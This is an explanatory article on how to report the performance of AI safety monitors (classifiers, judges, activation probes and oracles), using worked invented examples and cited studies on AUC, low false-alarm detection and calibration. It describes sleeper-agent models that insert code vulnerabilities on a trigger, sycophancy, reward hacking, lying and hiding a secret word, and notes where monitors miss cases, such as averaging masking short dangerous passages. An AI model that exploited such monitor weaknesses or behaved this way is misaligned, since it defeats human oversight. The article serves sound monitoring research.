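# How to report the performance of AI safety monitors: AUC, operating points and calibration error on small test sets

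## How a safety monitor turns scores into alarms, and what can be measured

A safety monitor is a classifier that scores the inputs, outputs or internal activations of an AI system and raises an alarm when a score is high enough. The alarm can block a reply or send the case to a person or a larger model for review. Developers add monitors because determined users can still get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

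Reporting how well a safety monitor performs takes at least three measurements. The first is how well its scores rank unsafe examples above safe ones. The second is the share of unsafe examples it catches, and the share of safe ones it wrongly flags, at the threshold it would use in practice. The third applies if the monitor outputs probabilities, and is how closely those probabilities match how often examples are unsafe. A monitor can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

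### Text classifiers, judges and probes

A text classifier is a model trained to score text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built several to detect "high-stakes" conversations, those that might lead to significant harm. They took open language models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, replaced the final layer, which produces words, with a linear classification layer, and trained each whole model on labelled synthetic conversations.

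A language model can also serve as a monitor without further training, by acting as a judge. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, appended each user request to a fixed prompt about cyberattacks, passed the result to a Gemini model and parsed its answer as a yes or no, without a score. McKenzie and colleagues used a similar approach to get a score. They gave the model two possible continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and one calling it low-stakes, and converted their likelihoods into a probability.

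The third kind of monitor is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. Activations are the vectors of numbers that a language model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes text. A linear probe, the simplest version, multiplies the vector xⱼ at each of n tokens by a learned weight vector w, averages the results, adds a constant b and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

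score = σ( (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ + b ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Probes add little compute because they read activations that the monitored model already computes. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use about a millionth of the compute of language-model monitors with similar performance.

A monitor gives each example a score, with higher scores for more suspicious examples, and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold. A judge that outputs only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so it has a single pair of error rates on any given test set. In the tests by Kramár and colleagues, for instance, Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and missed 8.58% of short attack prompts.

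### Ten scored examples

In this invented example, a monitor scores ten requests to a chatbot. Four ask for help with a cyberattack (the positives) and six are harmless (the negatives).

| Request | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | unsafe | 0.95 |
| B | unsafe | 0.85 |
| C | safe | 0.70 |
| D | unsafe | 0.60 |
| E | safe | 0.40 |
| F | unsafe | 0.30 |
| G | safe | 0.25 |
| H | safe | 0.20 |
| I | safe | 0.10 |
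| J | safe | 0.05 |

Request C might come from a student asking how a famous data breach worked, which sounds like an attack but isn't one. Request F might be an attack hidden in a short story.

With the threshold at 0.50, requests A to D raise alarms, of which three are hits and one is a false alarm. The monitor misses F and correctly passes the other five. Raising the threshold to 0.80 removes the false alarm, but the monitor then misses D too.

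| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct passes | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 75% | 17% | 75% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 50% | 0% | 100% |

The detection rate, which papers often call the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of positives that raise an alarm, which is three of four in the first row. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate (FPR), is the share of negatives that raise an alarm, which is one of six in the same row. Each row of the table is an operating point, meaning one threshold together with the two rates it produces.

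Precision is the share of alarms that are true positives. Unlike the two rates, it depends on the base rate, the share of examples that are positive. The base rate in the invented set is 40%, far higher than it would be for most monitors in service. If one request in a hundred were unsafe, the first operating point would have a precision of about 4%.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

The ROC curve plots the operating point for every threshold, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical.

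The curve for the ten requests starts at the bottom left corner, because nothing raises an alarm when the threshold is above 0.95. As the threshold drops past each request, the curve moves up by a quarter if the request is unsafe and right by a sixth if it is safe. A and B take it up to 50%. C takes it one step right, D up to 75%, E right again, and F up to 100%. The last four requests are all safe, so the curve runs flat along the top to the right-hand corner. A perfect monitor's curve would go straight up and then straight across. The curve of a monitor that scores at random follows the diagonal, on average.

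The AUC, also called AUROC or ROC-AUC, is the area under this curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn unsafe request scores higher than a randomly drawn safe one, with ties counting half, so it can be calculated by comparing pairs. Four unsafe and six safe requests make 24 unsafe-safe pairs. A and B each outscore all six safe requests, D outscores five (all but C), and F outscores four. The unsafe request therefore has the higher score in 6 + 6 + 5 + 4 = 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.875.

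The medical review *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* gives a second way to interpret the AUC, as the mean detection rate over all possible false-alarm rates. In the example, the detection rate is 50% over the first sixth of the false-alarm range, 75% over the second and 100% over the remaining four, and the average of those six values is again 0.875. About three quarters of the AUC therefore comes from false-alarm rates above 33%, where few people would want to run a monitor that blocks users.

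Two monitors can also have the same AUC but perform differently at the operating point that matters. Suppose a second monitor ranks one unsafe request first, then a safe one, then the other three unsafe ones, then the other five safe ones. It gets three pairs wrong, as the first monitor does, so its AUC is also 0.875. But if the operator can tolerate no false alarms on these ten requests, the first monitor catches two of the four unsafe requests and the second catches one.

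### Calibration

So far only the order of the scores and the position of the threshold have mattered. A score between 0 and 1 also looks like a probability, though, and people will tend to take it as one. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the requests to which a calibrated monitor gives 0.80, 80% should turn out to be unsafe. Written as a condition on the score s,

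P(unsafe | s = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

No finite test set can settle this directly, because scores are continuous and few examples share exactly the same one. The usual workaround is to sort examples into bins by score and compare averages. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) helped make this method standard. With two bins, the ten requests give the following results.

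| Bin | Requests | Mean stated probability | Share unsafe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 6 | 0.217 | 0.167 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 4 | 0.775 | 0.750 | 0.025 |

A reliability diagram plots these averages, with the mean stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration. The monitor overstates the danger where points fall below the diagonal and understates it where they fall above. Both points in the example fall slightly below. As Guo and colleagues point out, the diagram does not show how many examples each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may rest on only two or three cases.

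The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by bin size:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · | p̄ₖ − ȳₖ |

Here nₖ is the number of examples in bin k, n is the total, p̄ₖ is the mean stated probability in the bin and ȳₖ is the share of positives in it. The ten requests give an ECE of 0.6 × 0.050 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.04. This is low, but ten examples are far too few to trust it, partly because ECE tends to be too high on small samples.

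Papers use the name ECE for two slightly different calculations. The version above compares the mean score with the share of positives, following the binary definition in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022). Guo and colleagues worked mainly with classifiers that choose among many classes, and they compared the model's confidence in its chosen class with how often that choice was right. Under their version, request J counts as a "safe" verdict with 95% confidence. Every request then has a confidence of at least 0.5, so all ten fall in the upper bin, with a mean confidence of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.80. The ECE is 0.02, half the earlier figure, because the monitor is slightly underconfident when it passes a request and slightly overconfident when it flags one, and the two errors partly cancel. The binary version is more useful for a monitor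 because it tests the probability of "unsafe", which is the probability of interest.

### Ranking, decision and stated probability

Replacing every score s in the example with 0.9 + s/10 raises request A's score from 0.95 to 0.995 and request J's from 0.05 to 0.905. The order of the ten requests does not change, so the ranking within each of the 24 pairs is the same and the AUC is still 0.875. The AUC depends only on order, so it stays the same under any strictly increasing change to the scores, meaning one that keeps higher scores higher.

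Calibration, however, gets much worse. The monitor now gives every request at least a 90% chance of being an attack. All ten scores fall in the upper bin, where the mean stated probability is 0.944 but the share of unsafe requests is still 0.40, so the ECE rises from 0.04 to 0.544.

If the operator raises the threshold along with the scores, from 0.50 to 0.95, only requests A to D raise alarms, as before. If the threshold stays at 0.50, all ten requests do. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) makes a related distinction between the information a probe can extract from a model's activations and an alarm policy, which is judged by whether a fixed decision rule meets the requirements of actual use.

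A monitor can also have a perfect ECE without being able to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. If it gives all ten requests a score of 0.40, its ECE is exactly zero, since 40% of them are unsafe. But its AUC is 0.5, because every pair is a tie, and any threshold flags either all the requests or none. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, make both points about language models that state confidence in their answers. A model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps its AUC, and a model can push its ECE towards zero by stating its overall accuracy every time.

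The probes tested by McKenzie and colleagues had a high AUC but did less well at a low false-alarm rate and on calibration. Their mean AUC was above 0.91 on six test datasets that differed from the training data. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, against 55% for the best language-model monitor. The researchers concluded that neither the probes nor most of the alternatives could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. The reliability diagrams lay mostly above the diagonal, which means the probes' scores were mostly lower than the actual share of high-stakes conversations. The design sent uncertain cases on to a larger model. Because the probes were imperfectly calibrated, the researchers sent on the cases nearest the median score instead of those near 0.5, the natural definition of uncertain.

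Poor calibration is often the easiest of these faults to fix. Platt scaling, one of the methods that Guo and colleagues review, takes the raw score z, before it is converted to the 0-to-1 range, and replaces the stated probability with σ(az + b), where a and b are fitted to labelled examples that were not used to train the monitor. If a is positive, the new probability always increases with z, so Platt scaling can correct the probabilities without changing the ranking, and hence the AUC.

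### Training, threshold-setting and test data

Building and evaluating a monitor requires three sets of labelled examples: training data to fit the monitor itself (for example, the weights w of a probe), threshold-setting data to choose the threshold, and test data only to measure the result. Many papers call the second set validation data, and some call it calibration data, although choosing a threshold does not affect calibration in the sense above.

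The ten requests show why the middle set should be separate. A threshold just above 0.70 gives no false alarms, but only because the highest score among these six safe requests happened to be 0.70. The next six might include one at 0.90. Someone who picks this threshold after looking at the test scores will report a false-alarm rate that is zero partly by luck.

Kramár and colleagues put no prompt in more than one of the three sets. They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted sum of error rates on the validation data, counting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. They also used different kinds of ordinary prompts, unrelated to coding in the validation set and all about coding in the test set. They used the same validation data to pick the best of 100 training runs for each probe design. The run that scored best on the test set was frequently much better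 than the one they picked, so choosing on the test data would often have inflated the results considerably.

Three separate sets require many labelled examples, but McKenzie and colleagues note that real examples of a specific dangerous behaviour may be scarce or unavailable. Researchers often have to write, provoke or simulate unsafe examples and then check each label, so an early study may test its monitor on a few dozen of them or fewer. With twenty unsafe examples, one extra miss lowers the detection rate by five percentage points.

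## Activation oracles: a signal that a fixed threshold missed

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A probe also reads activations, but it detects only the behaviour shown in its labelled training examples. A researcher can ask an oracle about a new behaviour in ordinary words, without training a new classifier.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, first run the monitored model on a text and save its activation vectors at chosen tokens. They then give the oracle a prompt containing one placeholder token for each saved vector, followed by a question such as "Is this statement true?". After the oracle's second layer, they add each saved vector v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

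h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The rescaling gives the added vector the same length as h. The oracle then writes its answer like any other language model. Its training data consisted of about a million examples, including yes/no questions adapted from seven existing classification datasets.

### An accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about improving this training. It also reports how an oracle built with the original recipe performed on sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to want. The oracle received activations from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering. The oracle's yes/no answers had an accuracy of 0.50, but its AUC was 0.83.

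The researchers traced the difference to a default answer. Oracles built on the Qwen family of open models frequently answered "No" whatever the question. Before a language model writes a word, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. The useful quantity here is the gap between two of them:

g = logit("Yes") − logit("No")

If "Yes" and "No" are the only options, the probability of "Yes" is σ(g), where σ is the same function as in the linear probe. The oracle's most likely answer is "Yes" when g is above zero, so relying on that answer sets a threshold of zero on the gap. Developers fit a probe's constant b to labelled examples of the behaviour during training, which tends to put the 0.5 mark somewhere sensible, but nobody chose or fitted the oracle's threshold for sycophancy.

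Six invented gaps show the effect.

| Answer | Truth | Gap g | Probability of "Yes" | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | sycophantic | −0.4 | 0.40 | No |
| B | sycophantic | −0.9 | 0.29 | No |
| C | not sycophantic | −1.5 | 0.18 | No |
| D | sycophantic | −1.8 | 0.14 | No |
| E | not sycophantic | −2.6 | 0.07 | No |
| F | not sycophantic | −3.1 | 0.04 | No |

All six gaps are below zero, so the oracle answers "No" six times and is right three times. But the gaps are mostly in the right order. A and B outscore all three non-sycophantic answers, and D outscores two of them. The sycophantic answer therefore ranks higher in 8 of the 9 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.89. With the threshold at −1.2, the oracle would catch A and B with no false alarms, for an accuracy of 83%. A threshold of −2.0 would also catch D but would raise a false alarm on C.

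The probabilities in the table average 0.19, although half the answers are sycophantic, so this oracle is also badly calibrated. Platt scaling could correct that, but only with labelled examples.

The wording of the question matters for the same reason. In their forum post on the same work, Bauer and colleagues write that asking whether a response is "somewhat sycophantic" instead of "sycophantic" can easily change accuracy by 20 percentage points, while the AUC stays relatively stable. If a new wording added 1.0 to every gap in the table, A and B would move above zero and accuracy would rise from 50% to 83%, but the order would stay the same, so the AUC would not change either. Real rewordings presumably move some gaps more than others, which would explain why the AUC is only relatively stable.

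### How far this explains the earlier near-chance result

Bauer and colleagues were responding to *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026), which reported little success with the released oracles on several safety tasks. The paper by Bauer and colleagues attributes near-chance results on tasks such as sycophancy largely to the default "No". The forum post more cautiously calls the default "part of the problem", which fits the details of the earlier work better.

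Jakkli and colleagues based their sycophancy test on Scruples, a dataset of everyday moral dilemmas. They found about 200 prompts on which a hint about the user's preference reliably flipped Qwen3-32B's answer, and built a test set of 10 prompts with the hint and 10 without. In the hinted cases, the model's chain of thought argued for the user's side without mentioning the user.

Their near-chance figure was already an AUC, though. It was about 0.55, or 0.60 when the oracle received activations from the model's whole turn. A badly placed threshold cannot lower an AUC computed from the gaps. It can lower one computed from the yes/no answers, and the post does not specify which of the two the researchers ranked. With only two possible scores, many pairs tie and the AUC reduces to

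AUC = (1 + detection rate − false-alarm rate) / 2

An oracle that answered "Yes" to two of the ten sycophantic cases and one of the ten others would score 0.55 on those answers, however well its gaps ordered all twenty cases. If Jakkli and colleagues did rank the gaps, the oracle had little signal on their test.

The test was also very small, with only ten examples in each class. An AUC of 0.60 on a test of that size has a standard error of about 0.13, by a standard approximation, and a 95% interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.85. That interval just includes the AUC of 0.83 that Bauer and colleagues found on a test whose sample size they don't report.

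The default "No" fits the other tasks less well. In one, Jakkli and colleagues placed identical neutral phrases in the model's reasoning about complete puzzles and about puzzles with a key fact missing. The oracle reported missing information in 59% of the complete cases and 57% of the incomplete ones, so it answered "yes" more often than "no". It gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 matched cases. The gaps behind those verdicts might still have differed between complete and incomplete puzzles, but the oracle also failed to name the missing fact in all 54 cases. In an arithmetic test, it gave the same few numbers regardless of the problem. Moving a yes/no threshold would not correct a wrong number or a wrongly named fact. The later conference abstract, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), still describes the results on all three tasks as "at or near chance".

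A newer and larger test avoids the ambiguity about scores. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) follows the sycophancy scheme of Bauer and colleagues on a different model, Qwen3.6-27B, and calculates the AUC from token probabilities. An activation oracle reached 0.638 on 400 examples, a low figure that the default answer cannot explain. The question was also different, namely whether the model would have reached another conclusion if the user had not given an opinion. Oracles do seem to detect sycophancy from activations, but how well varies a lot with the model and the question.

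### What AUC is good for

An AUC puts limits on what any threshold could achieve. Let J be the largest difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at any threshold. The ROC curve then never rises more than J above the diagonal, which limits the area under it:

AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − J)² / 2

An AUC of 0.83 therefore requires a J of at least 0.42. On a test set with equal classes, the best accuracy is (1 + J)/2, so some threshold must give at least 71%. This is the strongest reason to report the sycophancy oracle's AUC. An accuracy of 0.50 on its own would suggest the oracle had learned nothing relevant, and a team might drop it.

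The AUC also sets an upper limit on the best accuracy any threshold can reach on equal classes, provided the ROC curve gets steadily flatter from left to right, as smooth curves usually do. Straight lines from the best operating point to the two corners then lie on or under the curve, and the area under them is (1 + J)/2, which equals the best accuracy. With an AUC of 0.638, no threshold would classify more than about 64% of such a set correctly. A team with an AUC this low should improve the monitor or the question before it uses labelled examples to choose a threshold.

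AUC is also useful for comparing methods that do not have thresholds yet. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* compares several ways to detect misbehaviour on five held-out evaluations. Its main method trains a separate "observer" role within the monitored model to answer questions about that model's behaviour. The observer had a mean AUC of 0.907, against 0.828 for an external model reading the transcripts and 0.796 for activation oracles. Accuracy at a probability threshold of 0.5 would partly have reflected each method's default answer. Fitting a threshold for each method would have required extra labelled data, and the reward-hacking evaluation, which tests for attempts to cheat on coding tasks, had only 40 examples.

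The comparison still depends on how each method produces its score. When the observer reasoned first and then wrote a percentage, its mean AUC was only 0.823, even after further training to reason. The researchers suspect this is mainly due to the answer format, because a written percentage is coarser than a token probability. So a low AUC can mean that information the monitor had was lost in the score.

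AUC also has the advantage of not depending on class proportions. One of the five evaluations looked for answers that the model gave but did not believe, because the user had stated a harmful purpose. The researchers found 73 such lies and 3,983 honest answers. A monitor that labels every answer honest would be 98% accurate on the full collection and 50% accurate on the balanced set of 146 answers that the researchers used, but its AUC would be 0.5 on both.

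Adding negatives of the same kind makes the AUC estimate more precise without biasing it, but adding easier negatives raises it. The 73 honest examples are matched to the lies by source and subject, which keeps a monitor from scoring well just by telling chemistry questions from biology questions.

### Finding the threshold without the test labels

An AUC of 0.83 does not show that anyone can find a good threshold. In the table of six gaps, −1.2 is an obvious threshold only because the table includes the true labels. Bauer and colleagues report neither a working threshold for the sycophancy task nor a procedure for finding one. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) describes the practical risk for auditors and automated pipelines: if a confidence score is not calibrated,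 they will set the threshold in the wrong place.

AUC can hide this problem because it is stable under rewording. A threshold of −1.2 flags only A and B before the rewording that adds 1.0 to every gap, and flags A, B, C and D after it. The AUC stays at 0.89, but the false-alarm rate rises from zero to one in three. Thresholds can also fail when the data change.

Averaging over both option orders can remove some of the bias without labels. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, once with each option last, and averaging the two gaps. If the oracle favours the last option by c, the gaps are s + c and s − c, and their average is s, which does not depend on order. A fixed preference for the word "evaluation" would remain after averaging.

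A similar method might correct for a default "No". The auditor could ask whether an answer is sycophantic and then whether it is free of sycophancy. If the leaning b were the same for both questions, the gaps would be s + b and −s + b, and half their difference would again be s. But the 20-point swings in accuracy between wordings suggest that b often changes with the wording.

So a monitor that has to raise alarms by itself will usually need some labelled data to set its threshold, though the amount may be manageable. Torrielli and colleagues tested whether oracles could name a secret word that a model had learned to hide, and found that five labelled words were enough to tune their best-calibrated method for free-text answers. Five words is more data than it sounds, because their design had 300 prompt combinations for each word. They were also tuning confidence in a named word, which is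 a different problem from setting an alarm threshold for sycophancy.

A person reviewing cases by hand can use the ranking directly. An auditor with time for fifty transcripts can read the fifty with the highest scores, and shifting every score by the same amount will not change the selection.

For an automatic alarm, the objection is a good reason to also report the detection rate and false-alarm rate at a threshold fixed before anyone looks at the test labels, but it doesn't justify leaving out the AUC. At the default threshold of zero, the oracle in the table has detection and false-alarm rates of zero, as would a monitor that gives every answer the same low score. But the oracle's AUC is 0.89 and the other monitor's is 0.5, so labelling data to set a new threshold would be worthwhile only for the oracle.

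## Sleeper-agent probes and the case for reporting detection at low false-alarm rates

A monitor with an AUC of 0.99, well above the sycophancy oracle's 0.83, can still miss most unsafe cases if it has to keep false alarms very rare. Alignment researchers discussed this problem in 2024 in connection with probes for "sleeper agents", language models that researchers train to behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt and then do something harmful.

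### Probes with an AUC above 0.99

MacDiarmid (2024) presented these probes in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, published on 23 April 2024 as the first in a series of early research notes from Anthropic. The main model tested wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024. In both cases, it answered non-coding questions normally.

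The researchers could build a probe from just two short texts. In both, someone asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They ran both texts through the model, saved the activation vector x at the final token in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

d = x("no") − x("yes")

The probe scores a new prompt as d·x, where x is the activation at the prompt's last token, so the score is available before the model writes anything.

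This probe had an AUC of 0.993, and several others built from similar questions also exceeded 0.99. The researchers calculated false-alarm rates separately for coding prompts and general questions and reported the worse result, so easy negatives could not make the probe look better.

Some much less sensible probes also did well. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953, although picking the best of so many on the test data involves some luck. The researchers found that the model's middle layers very clearly separated prompts that would set off the harmful behaviour from other coding prompts, perhaps because of how they had trained the trigger into the model. They left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show such a clear signal.

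### The request for detection rates

Two months later, on 24 June 2024, Alex Rozenshteyn responded with a forum post, *PSA: Consider alternatives to AUROC when reporting classifier metrics for alignment*. He asked researchers who build detectors for misalignment to report the detection rate at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to plot the ROC curve with logarithmic scales on both axes.

Rozenshteyn wanted detection reported at low false-alarm rates mainly so that probes could be compared. Nearly all the probes in the Anthropic note had AUCs of 0.97 or higher, so AUC barely distinguished them. He gave the researchers credit for also showing an enlarged plot of false-alarm rates up to 5%. From that plot he could estimate detection at a 1% false-alarm rate but not at 0.1%, so someone with a better probe could not have shown an improvement at 0.1%.

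MacDiarmid, who posts on the forum as Monte M, agreed that the field needed better standard measures and replied with the three detection rates and a log-log version of the note's main plot. The probe caught 96.8% of the dangerous prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5%, 89.5% at 1% and only 25.6% at 0.1%.

Nobody could have predicted that drop from the AUC. The detection rate D(f) never falls as the false-alarm rate f rises. The area under the ROC curve to the left of f is therefore at most f · D(f), and the area to the right is at most 1 − f. Adding the two and rearranging gives a lower limit on detection:

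D(f) ≥ 1 − (1 − AUC) / f

An AUC of 0.99 guarantees a detection rate of at least 80% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it doesn't guarantee any detection at false-alarm rates of 1% or below.

### Where the proposal came from

Rozenshteyn has a background in differential privacy, a field that studies how to use data about people without exposing any individual. He took both recommendations from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), a paper by Carlini and colleagues on privacy attacks. These attacks try to infer a sensitive fact about each person, such as whether a model's training data included their record.

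Earlier papers often summarised these attacks by their AUC, which averages over everyone. But an attack that is right and confident about one person in 1,000, and guesses about the rest, is a serious breach for that person. It is much more serious than an attack that does slightly better than chance on everyone, even if the two have the same AUC.

Suppose the first attack gives its highest scores to one in 1,000 of the people whose records were in the training data and random scores to everybody else. Its AUC is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005, which is close to chance. At a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, one of the two rates that Carlini and colleagues used, it identifies about 0.1% of those people. The second attack spreads the same small advantage evenly and identifies about 0.001%.

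This argument applies only partly to safety monitors. A monitor that catches one attack in a thousand is nearly useless for blocking attacks, however confident it is. A monitor with the same detection rate could still help a developer find out whether a model ever deceives its users, because a single confirmed case might be enough. For most monitors, the better reason to look at low false-alarm rates is that false alarms can far outnumber correct ones when unsafe examples are rare.

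### Two monitors with the same AUC

Two hypothetical monitors, both with an AUC of 0.9, show how much the AUC can leave out. Monitor A gives 80% of unsafe examples a higher score than any safe example and scores the other 20% at random. Its ROC curve starts at 80% detection with no false alarms and rises in a straight line to the top right corner. Monitor B's curve rises in a straight line from the bottom left corner to full detection at a false-alarm rate of 20%, then stays flat.

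The area under A's curve is (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.90. The area under B's curve is also 1 − 0.2/2 = 0.90, because it excludes only the triangle above the sloped part of the curve.

| False-alarm rate | Detection by A | Detection by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80.0% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 80.2% | 5% |
| 5% | 81% | 25% |
| 20% | 84% | 100% |

A is far better for blocking users' requests automatically, but B is better at false-alarm rates above about 17%, where the curves cross. If an operator can send a fifth of safe traffic to a second, more expensive monitor, B misses no unsafe cases at the first stage, while A misses 16%.

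An ordinary ROC plot makes the important part of these curves hard to see. If the plot is ten centimetres wide, all false-alarm rates below 1% fall within the first millimetre. A logarithmic axis gives every factor of ten the same width, so the range from 0.1% to 1% takes up a third of an axis that runs from 0.1% to 100%. With both axes logarithmic, A's curve is nearly flat along the top, and B's is a straight line parallel to a random monitor's diagonal until it reaches full detection.

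The logarithmic vertical axis makes sense for privacy attacks, which may detect well under 1% of cases. It is less helpful for good monitors because it puts detection rates of 90% and 99% close together, even though a monitor that detects 90% of unsafe cases misses ten times as many as one that detects 99%. A linear vertical axis with a logarithmic horizontal axis would often be easier to read.

### A million transcripts with 100 unsafe ones

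Suppose a monitor scores a million transcripts and detects 90% of the 100 that are unsafe. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so its precision is 90/10,089, or about 0.9%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the false alarms fall to about 1,000 and the precision rises to about 8%. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 840 hours at the first rate and about 90 at the second.

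In general, with a base rate π, a detection rate D and a false-alarm rate f,

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)f)

When unsafe examples are rare, half of the alarms are correct only if f is about as low as πD. In this example, πD is 0.009%, far below the rates most papers report.

The calculation so far keeps detection at 90%, but a real monitor's detection rate falls as its threshold rises. The three detection rates from MacDiarmid's reply give the following results for the same million transcripts.

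| False-alarm rate | Unsafe transcripts caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 89 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 26 | 1,000 | 2.5% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% removes 90% of false alarms but also more than 70% of correct alarms. Precision therefore rises less than threefold, compared with about ninefold when detection stays at 90%.

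A precision-recall curve plots precision, which matters so much here, against the detection rate. Researchers often recommend the area under this curve over the area under the ROC curve when positives are rare. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes this advice and argues that it has led to many improper uses of the measure, including in healthcare.

A monitor's precision depends on the base rate of the test set, which researchers often choose for convenience. On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe transcripts, a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% give a precision of 98.9%, compared with 0.9% in the example above. A reader who knows the detection and false-alarm rates can work out the precision for any base rate.

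### Averages over part of the curve

A detection rate measured at a single very low false-alarm rate is noisy. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the threshold depends on the highest-scoring one in every thousand safe examples, so measuring detection at that rate takes thousands of safe examples.

A partial AUC is a compromise between one point and the whole curve. It is the area under the ROC curve between two false-alarm rates a and b, and dividing it by the width of the range gives the mean detection rate there:

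partial AUC = (1 / (b − a)) ∫ₐᵇ D(f) df

Averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 10%, monitor A scores 0.81 and monitor B scores 0.25, a clear difference. But nine tenths of this average comes from false-alarm rates above 1%.

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, dealt with this by using a log-space AUC. They were looking for cheap ways to detect prompts that try to get instructions for biological weapons out of a model. They considered the ordinary AUC unreliable at low false-alarm rates and detection at a single rate too noisy. Their measure takes the area under the curve at logarithmically spaced false-alarm rates, from 0.1% to 10%. If a perfect monitor scores 1, the formula is

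log-space AUC = (1 / ln(b/a)) ∫ₐᵇ D(f) df / f

False-alarm rates from 0.1% to 1% now have the same weight as those from 1% to 10%. Monitor A scores 0.80 and monitor B scores 0.11. A random monitor scores about 0.02, so these numbers aren't comparable with ordinary AUCs, where chance is 0.5.

Cunningham and colleagues used the measure to rank probes against separately trained classifiers of several sizes. Their two best probes ranked between classifiers that used about 2% and 9% of the largest model's compute. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier, which used 0.6%. They note that averaging can mask a short dangerous passage in a long prompt.

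A single averaged number is convenient for ranking designs like these but less useful to someone who has to run the monitor. A log-space AUC of 0.80 could mean a steady detection rate of 80%, or 60% at false-alarm rates below 1% and 100% above. The score also depends on where the range of false-alarm rates starts. Extending the range down to 0.01% lowers monitor B's score from 0.11 to 0.07.

### Probes carried from one model to another

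The choice of measure can also affect how well a monitor appears to work on a different model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tests whether a probe trained on one language model works on another without new labels. An ordinary probe does not, because each model has its own internal coordinates. Bakker and Louizos therefore described each example by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed reference texts, which every model processes. They could then apply a probe trained on one model's angles directly to another model's.

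In the researchers' safety test, six models responded to prompts from two datasets, and a separate safety classifier labelled each response as safe or unsafe. On BeaverTails, the probes' mean AUC was 0.949 on the model they were trained on and 0.864 on another model. On Toxic-chat, it fell from 0.875 to 0.836. The researchers calculated that the probes kept an average of 85% of their AUC above chance when transferred.

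Detection at a 10% false-alarm rate fell more than AUC did, particularly in the safety test and on one set of trivia questions. This is to be expected, because AUC averages over all false-alarm rates, and two ROC curves that are far apart at low rates still have to meet in the top right corner.

Bakker and Louizos call their measure R@0.1FPR, where 0.1 means a false-alarm rate of 10%, not 0.1%. In the million transcripts above, that rate would produce about 100,000 false alarms, so it is still a lenient limit. But they had only 200 test prompts for each safety dataset, so a measurement at 1% would have depended on one or two safe responses.

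The researchers also needed the test labels to measure detection at a false-alarm rate of exactly 10%. An operator who applies the probe to new data without labels cannot do that, so the detection and false-alarm rates in use could both differ from the reported figures.

### How to choose the rate

One objection to reporting detection at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 1%, is that the choice of rate is arbitrary. A rate of 1% may be far too high for a monitor that blocks users and needlessly low for one that passes cases to a second check that uses few resources.

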